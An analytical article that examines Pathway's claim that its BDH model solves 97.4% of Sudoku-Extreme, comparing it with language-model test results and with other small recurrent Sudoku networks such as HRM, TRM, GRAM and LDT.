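The most informative published description of the BDH Sudoku system is one sentence from Engdahl and colleagues, who say the system repeatedly refines a "visual state" until the puzzle's constraints hold. They cite a Pathway page, *Beyond Transformers: A New Architecture for Solving Sudoku*, which they date to 2025, so the system may be older than the March 2026 post.

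The word "visual" suggests that the system treats the puzzle as a grid rather than a line of text. This would be a change from the published language model, in which each token can draw only on the tokens before it. In a Sudoku, the first cell may depend on a clue in the last row. Pathway would have had to let information travel in both directions, and it hasn't explained how.

The nearest published account of the method is the set of equations for BDH-CQ, the model that Engdahl and colleagues built for visual puzzles:

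```
encode:  H₀ = E(q, S)
repeat:  Hᵣ₊₁ = F(Hᵣ, S)    for r = 0, 1, ..., R − 1
decode:  answer = G(H_R)
```

The middle line is the latent-reasoning step from the first section. The model runs this step *R* times. *E* turns the puzzle, *q*, into the first working state, *H*₀, and *G* turns the final state, *H*_R, into an answer. *E*, *F* and *G* are learned functions here, not the matrices from the earlier equations.

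For Sudoku, *H*₀ would represent the clues and blank cells, each application of *F* would update the whole grid, and *G* would output the digits. *S*, the memory of solved examples, might be unnecessary because the rules of Sudoku never change and the network could learn them in training.

Even for BDH-CQ, the equations give only an outline. Engdahl and colleagues keep the model's dimensions and exact update rules secret, so nobody else can tell how closely *F* follows the equations in the 2025 paper. They also say the complete system includes steps that prepare the input, construct candidate answers and rank them. If the BDH Sudoku system has similar steps, those steps could contribute to its score.

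The two systems also differ in when they stop. BDH-CQ applies *F* a set number of times, and it solves more tasks at higher effort settings. Refining a grid "until" it satisfies the constraints implies that something checks the grid against the rules after each round. The check could be part of the network or a short program outside it. A program that only stopped the network would give it little help, because it wouldn't identify the wrong digits. But it would let the system detect when it has failed, since a complete grid that keeps the clues and follows the rules must be the solution.

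### Refining a grid

The 4 × 4 puzzle from the previous section can illustrate repeated refinement. Its top row is a 1 followed by three blanks. The clues allow 2 or 4 in the second cell, 3 or 4 in the third, and only 3 in the fourth.

Suppose a program gives each possible digit in each cell a weight between 0 and 1, and starts with a strong but mistaken preference for a 4 in the second cell. In each round, it multiplies a digit's weight in one cell by (1 − the same digit's weight) for each of the other cells in the row, then rescales the weights in each cell to add up to 1. It updates all the cells at the same time.

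| Round | Second cell | Third cell | Fourth cell | Most likely row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4: 0.90, 2: 0.10 | 3: 0.60, 4: 0.40 | 3: 1 | 1 4 3 3 |
| 1 | 4: 0.84, 2: 0.16 | 4: 1 | 3: 1 | 1 4 4 3 |
| 2 | 2: 1 | 4: 1 | 3: 1 | 1 2 4 3 |

In the first round, the 3 in the fourth cell rules out a 3 in the third, which becomes a 4. In the second cell, the weight of 4 falls to 0.90 × (1 − 0.40) = 0.54 and the weight of 2 stays at 0.10. Rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.84 and 0.16. In the second round, the third cell is certain to be a 4, so the second cell changes to 2 and the row is correct.

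A trained network would learn its own rule for updating the state, probably a far more complicated one. Under this simple rule, a digit's weight can never recover once it reaches zero, but a network need not have that weakness.

*Small Models Solve Hard Puzzles* describes a small recurrent network that refines a whole draft in a similar way. The network starts with random digits and produces an improved solution in each of up to 16 cycles. Researchers can train this kind of network by scoring the draft after every step instead of only the last one. Sapient Intelligence's Hierarchical Reasoning Model learns this way, according to Poggio Lab, a research group at MIT. Pathway hasn't said how it trained the BDH Sudoku system.

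### "Backtrack when needed" without backtracking

The program in the example corrected a mistake by changing the second cell from 4 to 2, but it didn't carry out a search. In the same way, a network could "backtrack when needed", as Pathway's March post puts it, without the "solution backtracking" that the same post rules out.

A search program would have saved the grid before trying the 4 and recorded that 2 was still untried. After a contradiction, it would have restored the saved grid, erasing everything that followed from the 4.

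A network that revises cells in place has no such record. It computes each state from the one before, and it can change one digit while keeping others that it filled in at the same time. But it is not guaranteed to find the solution. It may settle on a grid that breaks the rules, alternate between two wrong grids, or run out of steps. A score of 97.4% is at least compatible with such a method, whereas a complete search would solve every puzzle given enough time.

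The score alone isn't enough to confirm that BDH works this way. A search that stopped early would also leave some puzzles unsolved, and a network could in principle learn to do something like a search within its working state. Pathway could show what happens by publishing the system's draft after each round for some puzzles.

### What Pathway has not disclosed

The missing details affect what the score means as well as whether anyone could reproduce it.

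| Undisclosed | Why it matters | Nearest published information |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Other networks that solve these puzzles may be much smaller or larger | 25 to 800 million in the main language experiment, 150 million for BDH-CQ |
| Number and source of training puzzles | Learning from 1,000 puzzles is much harder than learning from millions | The public training set has 3,831,994 puzzles |
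| Number of refinement steps and the rule for stopping | More steps cost more and may solve more puzzles | Eight layers in most of the language models, no number for BDH-CQ |
| Hardware and time per puzzle | Nobody can calculate a cost without them | About 0.85 seconds per task on an H200 chip for BDH-CQ |
| Basis of the "10x lower" cost | The ratio could refer to price, energy, computation or time | None |
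| Whether the system learned during the test | Later puzzles could benefit from earlier ones | BDH-CQ's parameters stay fixed while it solves tasks |

In a recurrent network, doubling the number of steps roughly doubles the computation without adding parameters. Even if Pathway published a small parameter count, it would therefore not show that the system needs little computation to run.

The March post says that BDH's mastery "doesn't just come from static pre-training", which raises the question of whether the system learned during the test. If it only kept earlier grids in memory, the effect might be small, but if it also received the correct solutions as it went along, its result would not be comparable with that of a network whose parameters and memory stay the same from puzzle to puzzle.

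### One architecture is not one model

Pathway says that BDH is "a single architecture that excels at both" language and games, but the language and Sudoku models are trained separately. A BDH model trained only on parliamentary proceedings can translate but can't solve Sudokus, and one trained only on Sudokus can't write a sentence.

Everything Pathway has published is consistent with it using separate models for language, visual puzzles and Sudoku. Kosowski and colleagues tested language models, and Engdahl and colleagues tested a model for visual puzzles. Pathway's March post says that a BDH-based model isn't limited to games or text, but the company hasn't reported language results for the model that scored 97.4% on Extreme Sudoku.

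Later statements suggest that a combined model didn't yet exist in August 2026. Engdahl and colleagues write that future systems could combine reasoning in language with reasoning in an internal state. In its announcement of the BDH-CQ results, Pathway lists building a "latent reasoning Large Language Model" among its plans. The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita reports in *Więcej inteligencji za mniej. Polacy stworzyli model, która może zmienić wyścig AI* that the company will use part of its new funding to train larger BDH models that can handle several tasks.

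The distinction matters because Pathway itself, in its March post, criticises earlier game-playing systems for needing a separately trained network for each game. On the published evidence, the same is true of BDH so far. Using one architecture for both kinds of task isn't unusual either, since the Hierarchical Reasoning Model is built from transformers, which are also used for language models. A stronger result would be a single trained model that solves Sudoku-Extreme and performs well on standard language tests.

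## How language models do on the same puzzles

Pathway's headline claim depends on language models' 0% as much as on BDH's 97.4%, because several other networks also solve hard Sudokus. The 0% comes from a test in 2025. In October 2026, three of the best language models solved between 44% and 68% of a small sample of Sudoku-Extreme.

### Where the 0% comes from

Wang and colleagues tested o3-mini at its "high" reasoning setting, DeepSeek R1, and Claude 3.7 with the 8K limit, sending the Sudokus to each model through its API. Their account of the evaluation doesn't give the prompt, the number of puzzles, or a token limit for o3-mini and R1. They presumably used a sample, since sending all 422,786 test puzzles to three language models would have been expensive. They write that the methods they compared with their own network "almost never manage to solve the tasks", so a language model may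 have solved a few puzzles.

A language model's score can depend heavily on these details. If Claude 3.7 had to stop after about 8,000 tokens, it may have run out of tokens before finishing. That wouldn't explain the zeros for o3-mini and R1 unless they had tight limits too.

Other researchers have since quoted the scores, which can make them look better established than they are. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) takes its Sudoku zeros from earlier papers but labels the Claude model "16k", so a reader could mistake one old test for a second one with a higher limit. The paper also concludes from the zeros that the general ability a model gains from pretraining doesn't transfer to this kind of puzzle, but three models with mostly unknown settings are weak evidence for such a broad claim.

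### The zeros of April 2026

*Lattice Deduction Transformers*, a paper that presents its own small Sudoku network, also reports tests of newer language models. Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GPT-5.4 were each given 200 Sudoku-Extreme puzzles in April 2026, and none solved any. The paper's summary, submitted in May, says that frontier language models score 0%.

Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, since a model with a true success rate of 1.5% would have only about a 5% chance of failing 200 times in a row (0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The reasoning settings might explain it. Many language models let the user choose how much they reason before answering, including not at all. The researchers describe the April models as using chain of thought but don't give their reasoning setting, although they do give one for October. Their prompt asked for only the completed grid, so a model with reasoning switched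 off would have had to write the 81 digits straight away.

The scores suggest that something like this happened. About a quarter of the test puzzles are easy, so a typical sample of 200 would include roughly 50 easy ones, and the models failed those too. They also scored 0% on Snowflake Sudoku, a variant in which the solver fills hexagons of six triangular cells with the digits 1 to 6. In October, newer models solved 96% to 100% of the Snowflake puzzles they received, usually in under a minute. The April Snowflake set differed from the October one in having one fixed layout for each size and including puzzles with extra clues, which would make them easier, but some of its puzzles may have been larger. Even so, it is suspicious that three leading models failed every puzzle in the April set.

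Better evidence comes from Waugh (2026), in *Pencil Puzzle Bench*, who tested 51 models on 300 logic puzzles of 20 types, including Sudoku. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 0.3% of them without extended thinking, Anthropic's name for reasoning before the answer, and 27.3% with it. GPT-5.2, an earlier relative of GPT-5.4, improved steadily as Waugh raised its reasoning effort:

| GPT-5.2's reasoning effort | Puzzles solved in one attempt |
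|---|---|
| None | 0.33% |
| Low | 2.3% |
| Medium | 9.3% |
| High | 20.7% |
| Extra high | 27.0% |

These are different puzzles, and Waugh didn't test GPT-5.4 or DeepSeek V4-Pro. But one would expect Opus 4.6 to score near zero with its reasoning off, so the April zeros probably show how language models do when they answer without reasoning first. If so, much of the apparent rise from 0% in April to 68% in October came from a change of settings. The April token counts would show whether the models reasoned, because a model that did would have written far more than 81 digits.

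### The scores of October 2026

The revised version of *Lattice Deduction Transformers* reports tests of Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol on 50 Sudoku-Extreme puzzles. Each model ran at "high" reasoning effort, with up to 100,000 output tokens and one hour per puzzle. The models received no solved examples and, judging by the paper's description, no tools. An answer counted only if it matched the solution exactly.

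| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 34 (68%) | 27 (54%) | 22 (44%) |
| Ended in a provider error | 6 | – | 11 |
| Reached the token limit | – | 14 | – |
| Returned a grid that breaks a rule | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Other failures | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Average tokens per puzzle | 28,336 | 50,794 | 18,797 |
| Average cost per puzzle | $1.42 | $1.02 | $0.19 |
| Cost per solved puzzle | $2.09 | $1.89 | $0.43 |

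The last row is the average cost divided by the share of puzzles solved. "Other failures" are the attempts not covered by the published counts. They include a few grids in which the model changed a clue. Some of these grids obeyed every Sudoku rule but solved a different puzzle.

Many of the failures were unfinished or interrupted attempts rather than wrong answers. Opus 5.5 reached the limit before finishing 14 puzzles, and some of the calls that ended in provider errors had run for up to 52 minutes. The researchers reasonably counted all of these as unsolved, since a user would have received no answer. The models might have solved more with a higher limit or a more reliable connection. GPT-6 Astra solved 77% of the 44 puzzles on which its calls didn't end in a provider error.

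Fifty puzzles is a small sample. A standard formula (the Wilson interval) gives a 95% range for a success rate *p* measured on *n* puzzles, with *z* = 1.96:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The range is about 54% to 79% for 34 out of 50 and 40% to 67% for Opus 5.5. These ranges overlap, so the test doesn't reliably show which of the two is better, but both are far above 0% and far below 97.4%.

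The models also solved hard puzzles. If the sample had the usual mix, about 12 or 13 of the 50 puzzles came from easy sources. Even if each model solved all of those, GPT-6 Astra must also have solved more than half of the hard ones, and GPT-6.1 Sol at least a quarter.

Opus 5.5 used on average more than six times the old limit of 8K tokens. Without the 14 puzzles on which it reached its own limit, the average is still about 32,000. Claude 3.7 is a different model and might have needed more or fewer tokens, but a test that stopped it at 8,000 would show little about whether it could have solved the puzzles.

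GPT-6 Astra used little more than half as many tokens as Opus 5.5 but cost more, because each token was about two and a half times as expensive. At these rates, running GPT-6 Astra on 250,000 puzzles would cost about $355,000, and even GPT-6.1 Sol would cost about $48,000. A full-scale comparison with BDH is therefore unlikely, but testing a few hundred puzzles would narrow the range considerably.

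Pathway's claim of "10x lower" cost looks oddly modest next to these three models' prices. BDH-CQ costs about $0.0007 per task on its visual puzzles. If the BDH Sudoku system costs a similar amount, it is hundreds of times cheaper per attempt than the cheapest of the three.

### What transformers supposedly cannot do

Pathway attributes the 0% score to how transformers work. It argues that a transformer has only about a thousand numbers per token to work with, and that each decision "gets locked in as text is generated". It says transformers therefore "simply cannot hold multiple candidate strategies in parallel" and can't reconsider an earlier move without writing out every intermediate step. In TechRadar, Stamirowska goes further and writes that reasoning under constraints is "precisely what the transformer architecture cannot do".

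Part of this is sound. An ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a fixed number of consecutive steps before producing its next token. Wang and colleagues use complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computation they need, to argue that a fixed-depth transformer working only on its internal numbers can't solve problems that need a long chain of dependent steps. A hard Sudoku is likely to need more steps than one pass through the layers allows.

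Writing out the reasoning removes that limit, because each new token starts another pass that can use everything written so far. It also lets the model backtrack. In the 26-clue puzzle, a model could write "try 4 in the seventh cell", follow the consequences until they conflict, and write "so that cell must be 1". The failed attempt stays in the text, but the model doesn't have to build on it. Only the final grid matters, and it comes after the reasoning. The October scores therefore refute "cannot" for language models that write out their reasoning.

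The figure of a thousand numbers doesn't support the argument well either. A table with one entry for each digit in each cell needs only 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 numbers, and it can mark every candidate in the grid at once. The small recurrent transformer in *Lattice Deduction Transformers* keeps such a table and solves nearly all of Sudoku-Extreme. A language model also isn't limited to the numbers for a single token, since attention lets it use those for all the earlier tokens. Even the 25-million-parameter transformer in Pathway's own comparison, which stores 8,640 numbers per token, would have about 245 million to use after 28,336 tokens, more than three times the size of the matching BDH model's memory.

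The evidence better supports a weaker version of Pathway's argument, that current language models seem to need a lot of writing to solve these puzzles. GPT-6 Astra used roughly 500 tokens per blank cell, with about 56 blanks per puzzle. The test can't show how much the model worked out between tokens, so "every intermediate thought" is probably an exaggeration. But $1.42 is expensive for one Sudoku, given that ordinary software solves thousands a second.

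Models also have more chances to make mistakes when they write out long reasoning. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), Utsho, Ameen and colleagues tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle, including Sudoku, at increasing difficulty. Accuracy was high on easy versions but tended to fall suddenly beyond a certain difficulty, and longer reasoning didn't reliably help. Utsho and colleagues expect genuine reasoning to get worse gradually, so they conclude that the models rely on brittle rules of thumb.

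But a sudden fall doesn't prove that. In the same paper, they point out that if each step is right with probability *p*, a solution of *L* steps succeeds with probability about *p*ᴸ. With the same method, a solver that gets 99.9% of steps right would complete 500 steps 61% of the time but 5,000 steps less than 1% of the time. A model that notices its mistakes can do better than the formula, which may partly explain why more reasoning helped so much in Waugh's tests.

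### What happens when language models train on Sudoku

As far as is known, all the scores so far come from models that were not trained specifically for the test. BDH presumably was trained on Sudokus, so it is fair to ask what a language model can learn from the same kind of practice. Stamirowska says in TechRadar, without citing an experiment, that such models produce plausible solutions but collapse on new configurations.

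*Lattice Deduction Transformers* reports an experiment that trained Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open language model, on 1,000 Sudoku-Extreme puzzles and their solutions. The model had to write the 81 digits without reasoning first. The researchers then drew 32 answers for each of 256 test puzzles, and none of the 8,192 answers was correct.

To check that the training worked at all, the researchers also trained separate model copies on easier puzzles, made by blanking a few random cells in complete grids.

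| Blank cells | Correct on a single attempt | At least one correct in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.6% | 99.6% |
| 4 | 84.1% | 91.8% |
| 16 | 55.9% | 71.9% |
| 32 | 8.7% | 16.4% |
| Natural puzzles (about 56) | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The model learned the task and the format when there was little to work out, but it failed as the answers came to depend on more unknown cells. Pathway describes this situation as being "locked in". The model has to commit to the top row before it has worked out the cells below, and it has nowhere to revise its choice. The experiment covers one small model, with one training run per difficulty level. The researchers made no extra puzzles by relabelling digits or rearranging rows, and the model never saw an example of written reasoning. The results therefore don't show that larger models would fail, or that this one would fail if it learned to reason in text.

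Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Hard, Not Too Easy*, gave language models a way to revise their answers. The language model reads the puzzle once and turns it into a set of internal numbers. A separate recurrent network then repeatedly updates a table of scores for every digit in every cell, restoring the clues after each update. Only the final table is used as the answer.

Their training method, FOCUS, chooses which unfinished grids the system practises on. It runs the current system on a puzzle, saves the intermediate states, and measures how much the error shrinks over the next few steps from each one. It then resumes training from the state whose improvement is closest to a target. For example, if the target were a 10% cut in error per step, about 66% of the error should remain after four steps (0.9⁴). This avoids states that are too easy to teach the system anything, where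 the error shrinks much faster, and states that are still too hard, where it hardly shrinks.

Chen and colleagues compared this with simpler training on 1,000 test puzzles:

| Language model | Direct answer | One update | Repeated updates | Repeated updates with FOCUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.5% | 0.5% | 7.2% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.5% | 0.3% | 16.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6% | 0.7% | 14.8% | 64.7% |
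| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 12.3% | 61.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.3% | 0.8% | 8.0% | 65.8% |

All five models scored 0% before any training. Training for direct answers barely helped any of them. Repeated updates helped somewhat, but the choice of practice material accounted for most of the improvement.

The recurrent network does the revising, and it learned partly from the predictions of an existing Sudoku network, so it would be too generous to say that these language models learned to solve Sudoku. The size of the language model makes almost no difference to the score, which suggests that the language model contributes little, and small recurrent networks without one score higher. The results support Pathway's view that a system benefits from revising an internal draft. They also show that developers can add this ability to a transformer-based language model without replacing the architecture.

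Flow language models can revise without a separate network. They refine a whole sequence together instead of writing it from left to right. In *Efficient Reasoning with Flow Language Models*, a flow model trained on Sudoku-Extreme solves 21.0% of puzzles after one refinement step and 36.7% after two. Further steps bring smaller gains.

### Whether writing a solver counts

A language model with access to Python could instead write a short program that searches for the solution. Pathway calls this "escaping" the game, as opposed to understanding it. Stamirowska accepts that this works, but only because the rules of Sudoku are precise enough to turn into an algorithm. She argues that the model can't do the same when rules depend on interpretation or a changing context.

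This argument has some merit. Sudoku solvers are a common programming exercise, so a model's training data may include hundreds of them. Writing another shows that the model can program, but not that it can work through a particular grid. If the test is meant to measure what a network can compute by itself, it makes sense to ban code for every system.

But Pathway also presents Sudoku as a model for practical problems, and there the objection is weaker. A hospital needs a staff rota that follows the rules, and it doesn't matter whether a network or a program found it. Putting a problem into a form that a solver can handle also takes skill, and is often the difficult part of the job. Researchers have been pairing language models with logic solvers for years, and *MaxSAT-Based Feedback for Guiding Vision-Language Models in Sudoku* (2026) cites several earlier systems, such as Logic-LM. Pathway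 hasn't shown that BDH can solve problems with vague rules either, because its Sudoku system had the advantage of the same precise rules.

Being able to run code doesn't guarantee that a language model will do well on these puzzles. A paper on the puzzle website Calcudoku compares ten free chatbots on the puzzle of that name, which is similar to Sudoku but adds arithmetic. The modes that could write and run code clearly did better than the fast modes, but only three of them were impressive.

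Some tools help by pointing out errors, without solving the puzzle. In a second set of tests, Waugh let models make one move at a time and ask a program whether the board broke any rules. On the puzzles it tried both ways, GPT-5.2 at its highest effort rose from 20.2% to 56.0%, at an average cost of $9.74 per attempt. The BDH Sudoku system may contain a similar check, if it refines the grid "until" the constraints hold. Anyone who bans tools would then need to specify whether such a check is allowed.

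Pathway's comparison is a reasonable test of unaided networks, provided that it uses current models with their reasoning switched on. But it leaves out the strongest way to get Sudokus solved, which is to have a language model write a solver program. One correct program would solve all 250,000 puzzles.

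## Other small networks trained on the same puzzles

Pathway's results table compares BDH only with language models. A closer comparison is with other small networks trained on Sudoku, and researchers have published many since mid-2025. When Pathway made its claim in March 2026, the best published results were almost equal to BDH's 97.4%. Several networks now score above 99%, one with only 800,000 parameters.

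### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Wang and colleagues' Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has a fast module and a slow module. The fast module updates its state at every step, using the puzzle, its own previous state and the slow module's state. The slow module updates only after the fast one has taken several steps, and the network reads its answer from the slow state. Wang and colleagues chose this design because ordinary recurrent networks tend to settle too early, after which further steps change almost nothing. In HRM, each update of the slow state gives the fast module a new input.

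*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) describes the network's two modules, each a transformer with four layers. In each round, the network runs the fast module twice and the slow module once, then repeats those three runs. It goes through up to 16 rounds, each starting from the state where the last one ended. A puzzle can therefore pass through 4 × 6 × 16 = 384 layers, although the network has only eight different ones.

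During training, the network gives a complete answer after every round. The training program then calculates the error in that answer, called the loss, and adjusts the parameters without tracing the error back into earlier rounds. The network is therefore trained to improve its latest answer. Not tracing the error back also saves memory, because the program doesn't have to store the earlier rounds.

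The network also learns when to stop. An extra output estimates the value of stopping now and of continuing, where stopping is worth 1 if the answer is right and 0 if wrong. Once stopping has the higher estimate, training moves on to another puzzle. According to Jolicoeur-Martineau, the network runs fewer than two rounds per Sudoku on average during training, but all 16 in the test. The learned stopping therefore speeds up training but doesn't directly improve the answers.

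HRM solves 55.0% of the test puzzles after training on 1,000. In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) found that its error falls smoothly from round to round when averaged over many puzzles. On a single puzzle, though, the error usually stays level for many rounds and then suddenly drops to zero. Sometimes it never drops, because the network has settled on a wrong grid. HRM could even fail on a Sudoku with one blank cell, apparently because its training included no nearly finished grids. Ren and Liu conclude that HRM's method is closer to guessing than to reasoning.

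If so, more guesses should help, and they did. Ren and Liu gave the network nine relabelled versions of each puzzle as well as the original and took a majority vote, which raised the score from 55.0% to 73.2%. Pooling the votes of ten copies of the network, saved at different points in training, raised it to 85.4%. Finally, they retrained the network with some partly solved puzzles included and reached 96.9%. About 30 points of the 42-point gain came from the extra votes, which required no change to the training.

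### The Tiny Recursive Model

Jolicoeur-Martineau, who developed the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) at a Samsung laboratory in Montreal, argues that HRM's two modules need no biological explanation. The slow state is simply the current answer, and the fast state holds the working behind it. TRM has a puzzle *x*, a draft answer *y* and working notes *z*, and uses one two-layer network, *f*, for both kinds of update:

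```
repeat 3 times:
    repeat 6 times:  z = f(x + y + z)
    y = f(y + z)
```

The network can distinguish the two updates because only the update of *z* includes the puzzle. Each round runs the network 21 times. As in HRM, there are up to 16 rounds, with a loss computed after each.

The change that helped most was tracing the error back through more steps during training. Within a round, HRM traces it through only the last run of each module. TRM traces it through the last seven runs of its network, which cover six updates of the notes and the final draft that follows. TRM scored 56.5% with HRM's shortcut and 87.4% with the longer trace.

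TRM achieved this with 5 million parameters and 1,000 training puzzles, each rearranged or relabelled about 1,000 times. A four-layer version did worse, which Jolicoeur-Martineau attributes to overfitting, where a network memorises its training examples instead of learning a method that works on new ones.

Other researchers' results for the same design vary widely. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* reports 79.5% for a public reproduction, while *Generative Recursive Reasoning* reports an average of 83.6% over three training runs. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) trained TRM twice with an adjusted recipe. The two runs peaked at 88.4% and 88.1%, but overfitting had reduced their scores to 70.0% and 84.6% by the end of training.

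A single published score can therefore depend on which run the researchers chose and when they stopped it. In one of these TRM runs, the final score was 18 percentage points below its best. Glass and colleagues picked the best points using some of the test puzzles, and they acknowledge that this slightly favours the result. Pathway hasn't said whether 97.4% is an average over several runs or the highest score from the best run.

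### Several attempts at one puzzle

A trained TRM normally follows the same path every time it receives the same puzzle, so running it again doesn't fix a wrong answer. *Speed is Confidence* (Dillon, 2026) found that relabeling the digits let TRM solve 89% of the puzzles it had failed. (This is Joshua Dillon, not the author of *Nerd Sniped*.) The network was evidently capable of solving most of them but had started down the wrong path.

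One of Dillon's remedies was to average the outputs of 12 attempts, which gave 91.5%. Taking the answer from whichever attempt stopped first gave 97.2%, because an attempt that settles quickly has usually found a consistent solution. Dillon also introduced variety during training by giving the network four starting states and adjusting the parameters only for the one with the smallest error. This network needed one attempt per test puzzle and averaged 96.9% across training runs, which ranged from 96.2% to 97.6%.

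*Generative Recursive Reasoning* describes GRAM, a network that adds a small random change to its slow state at each update. GRAM learns how large these changes should be and in which direction. Separate attempts therefore take different paths, and the most common answer is chosen. GRAM solves 86.6% of puzzles with one attempt, 93.6% with five and 96.1% with 20.

Twenty attempts need 20 times the computation of one, but this seems to be a better use of computation than one long attempt. When the researchers gave TRM 320 rounds, which took nearly as much computation as GRAM's 20 attempts, it scored 92.1%. It also took about 15 times as long, because the rounds must run one after another while the attempts can run at the same time.

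In *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model*, Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau (2026) reported a 98.75% score that later papers quote. They took a TRM that scored 87.28% and, without training it further, added random noise to its state in every round. They ran many attempts in parallel and used the network's stopping output, which estimates whether an answer is correct, to choose one answer.

The method of choosing among attempts matters a great deal. On one logic puzzle from *Pencil Puzzle Bench*, only eight of 100 noisy attempts found the solution, and the rest stayed stuck. A vote can easily miss a solution that so few attempts find. On a larger set from the same benchmark, voting over 100 attempts gave 86.2%, while picking the answer with the highest estimate gave 94.6%.

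The choice could be even easier for Sudoku, because a short program could check each finished grid against the rules. The network would then need to find the solution in only one of its attempts.

### Equilibrium Reasoners

*Equilibrium Reasoners* (Huang, Geng and Kolter, 2026) describes a network designed to address the problem of getting stuck. Its central idea is the attractor, a state towards which repeated updates pull nearby states. The earlier rule for finding the square root of 2 has two attractors, 1.4142, which it reaches from a start at 1, and −1.4142, which it reaches from a start at −1. If we want the positive root, starting at −1 leads to the wrong answer, and more steps won't correct it.

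A Sudoku network is meant to make the correct grid an attractor that is easy to reach. Huang and colleagues start the network from random states and add noise during training, so it learns to reach the solution from many different states. At test time, they can use more computation to run more steps, which lets an attempt settle, or to try more random starts, which makes it more likely that at least one attempt reaches the right attractor.

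To choose among attempts, they use a measure of how much the next update would change the state:

*r* = ‖*f*(*z*; *x*) − *z*‖

Here *z* is the state, *x* is the puzzle and *f* is the update. A small *r* means the attempt has settled. The answer can still be wrong, as the negative square root shows, but Huang and colleagues found that after their training, a smaller *r* was closely associated with fewer errors. The method doesn't need a program that knows the rules of Sudoku.

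They trained the network with at most 16 steps but tested it with as many as 1,024, equivalent to more than 40,000 layers. Extra starts helped only when each attempt had at least about four steps. With both more steps and extra starts, the network solved 99.8% of the puzzles. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* estimates that this takes about 210 trillion calculations per puzzle, roughly 500 times its estimate for TRM.

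### One solve by the Lattice Deduction Transformer

The Lattice Deduction Transformer (LDT) comes closest to how an ordinary Sudoku program works. It combines a small network, which rules out digits, with a search program written by people. On the 26-clue puzzle shown earlier, a solve could go like this:

1. **List the possibilities.** The program gives every blank cell the digits 1 to 9 and every clue cell only its clue.
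2. **Eliminate.** The network estimates how likely each remaining digit is to be possible, and the program removes those below about 10%. In the seventh cell of the top row, this might leave 1 and 4.
3. **Check.** If every cell has exactly one digit left, the program returns the grid. If a cell has none left, or if a separate output of the network signals a conflict strongly enough, the attempt has failed.
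4. **Guess.** Otherwise, the program picks an undecided cell at random and fills in the digit to which the network gives the highest score. Suppose it picks the seventh cell and fills in the 4, which is wrong.
5. **Repeat.** The network eliminates more digits. The 1 now has to go in the eighth cell, and after a few more guesses the program detects a conflict.
6. **Restart.** The program discards the attempt and begins again with the original puzzle. This time it may guess in a different cell, or start with the 1.

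Unlike a backtracking program, LDT keeps no record of its guesses, so it has to start over. To make the attempts differ, the program also randomly relabels, rotates or reflects the grid before each step, then reverses the change. It runs many attempts at once and returns the first solution.

The network trains by running the same process, so it practises on the unfinished and mistaken grids that its own guesses produce. The researchers weight removing a correct digit eight times as heavily as keeping a wrong one, because the first error ruins an attempt while the second only slows it down.

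LDT has 800,000 parameters and was trained on 1,000 puzzles. It solves 99.988% of the 422,786 test puzzles within 1,000 rounds of search and 99.999% within 10,000. It almost always gives either the right answer or none, and returned only four wrong grids in three full runs through the test set. When the researchers combined 15 of these networks and accepted a grid only if three agreed on it, they solved every test puzzle.

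Much of this accuracy comes from the search. When limited to one round, LDT leaves about 75% of the puzzles unsolved. But the search would take far longer without a good network. Training the network four times as long cut the median number of sequential network runs per solved puzzle from 1,142 to 162.

### Transformers among the solvers

These results show that Pathway's caption about what "transformer-based models cannot solve" is false of transformers as a class. Like HRM, LDT uses a transformer, which makes all its eliminations. LDT's developers based that network on Sotaku, an open-source Sudoku solver by the programmer Cheng Lou. Sotaku is also a recurrent transformer, and its second version solves 98.96% of the puzzles without LDT's search.

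Even simpler designs solve many of the puzzles. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* reports that a plain recurrent transformer solved 51.4% of 500 test puzzles, although one without recurrence solved almost none. Unlike these networks, the best version of TRM has no attention. Jolicoeur-Martineau replaced it with a simpler way of mixing information between cells, which raised the score from 74.7% to 87.4%. Even so, the 74.7% score shows that a network with attention can solve most of the puzzles.

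### The scores side by side

The table lists the main results in rough chronological order. "One run" means the network works on each puzzle once, however many rounds that takes.

| Network | Parameters | Training puzzles | Exact accuracy | Attempts or search | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 million | 1,000 | 55.0% | One run | June 2025 |
| TRM, as published | 5 million | 1,000 | 87.4% | One run | October 2025 |
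| TRM, public reproduction | 5 million | 1,000 | 79.5% | One run | Tested in 2026 |
| Dillon's four-start TRM | 7 million | 1,000 | 96.9% | One run | January 2026 |
| Dillon's standard TRM | 7 million | 1,000 | 97.3% | Eight altered versions of each puzzle | January 2026 |
| HRM with Ren and Liu's changes | 27 million | 1,000 | 96.9% | Vote over ten saved networks and relabelled puzzles | January 2026, revised in March |
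| BDH Sudoku system | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 97.4% | No "solution backtracking", otherwise undisclosed | 17 March 2026 |
| GRAM | About 10 million | 1,000 | 86.6% | One run | May 2026 |
| GRAM | About 10 million | 1,000 | 96.1% | Vote over 20 runs | May 2026 |
| TRM with noise | 5 million | 1,000 | 98.75% | Best of many runs | May 2026 |
| Equilibrium Reasoners | 5 million | 1,000 | 99.8% | Many more steps and several random starts | May 2026 |
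| LDT | 800,000 | 1,000 | 99.988% | Up to 1,000 rounds of search | May 2026, since revised |
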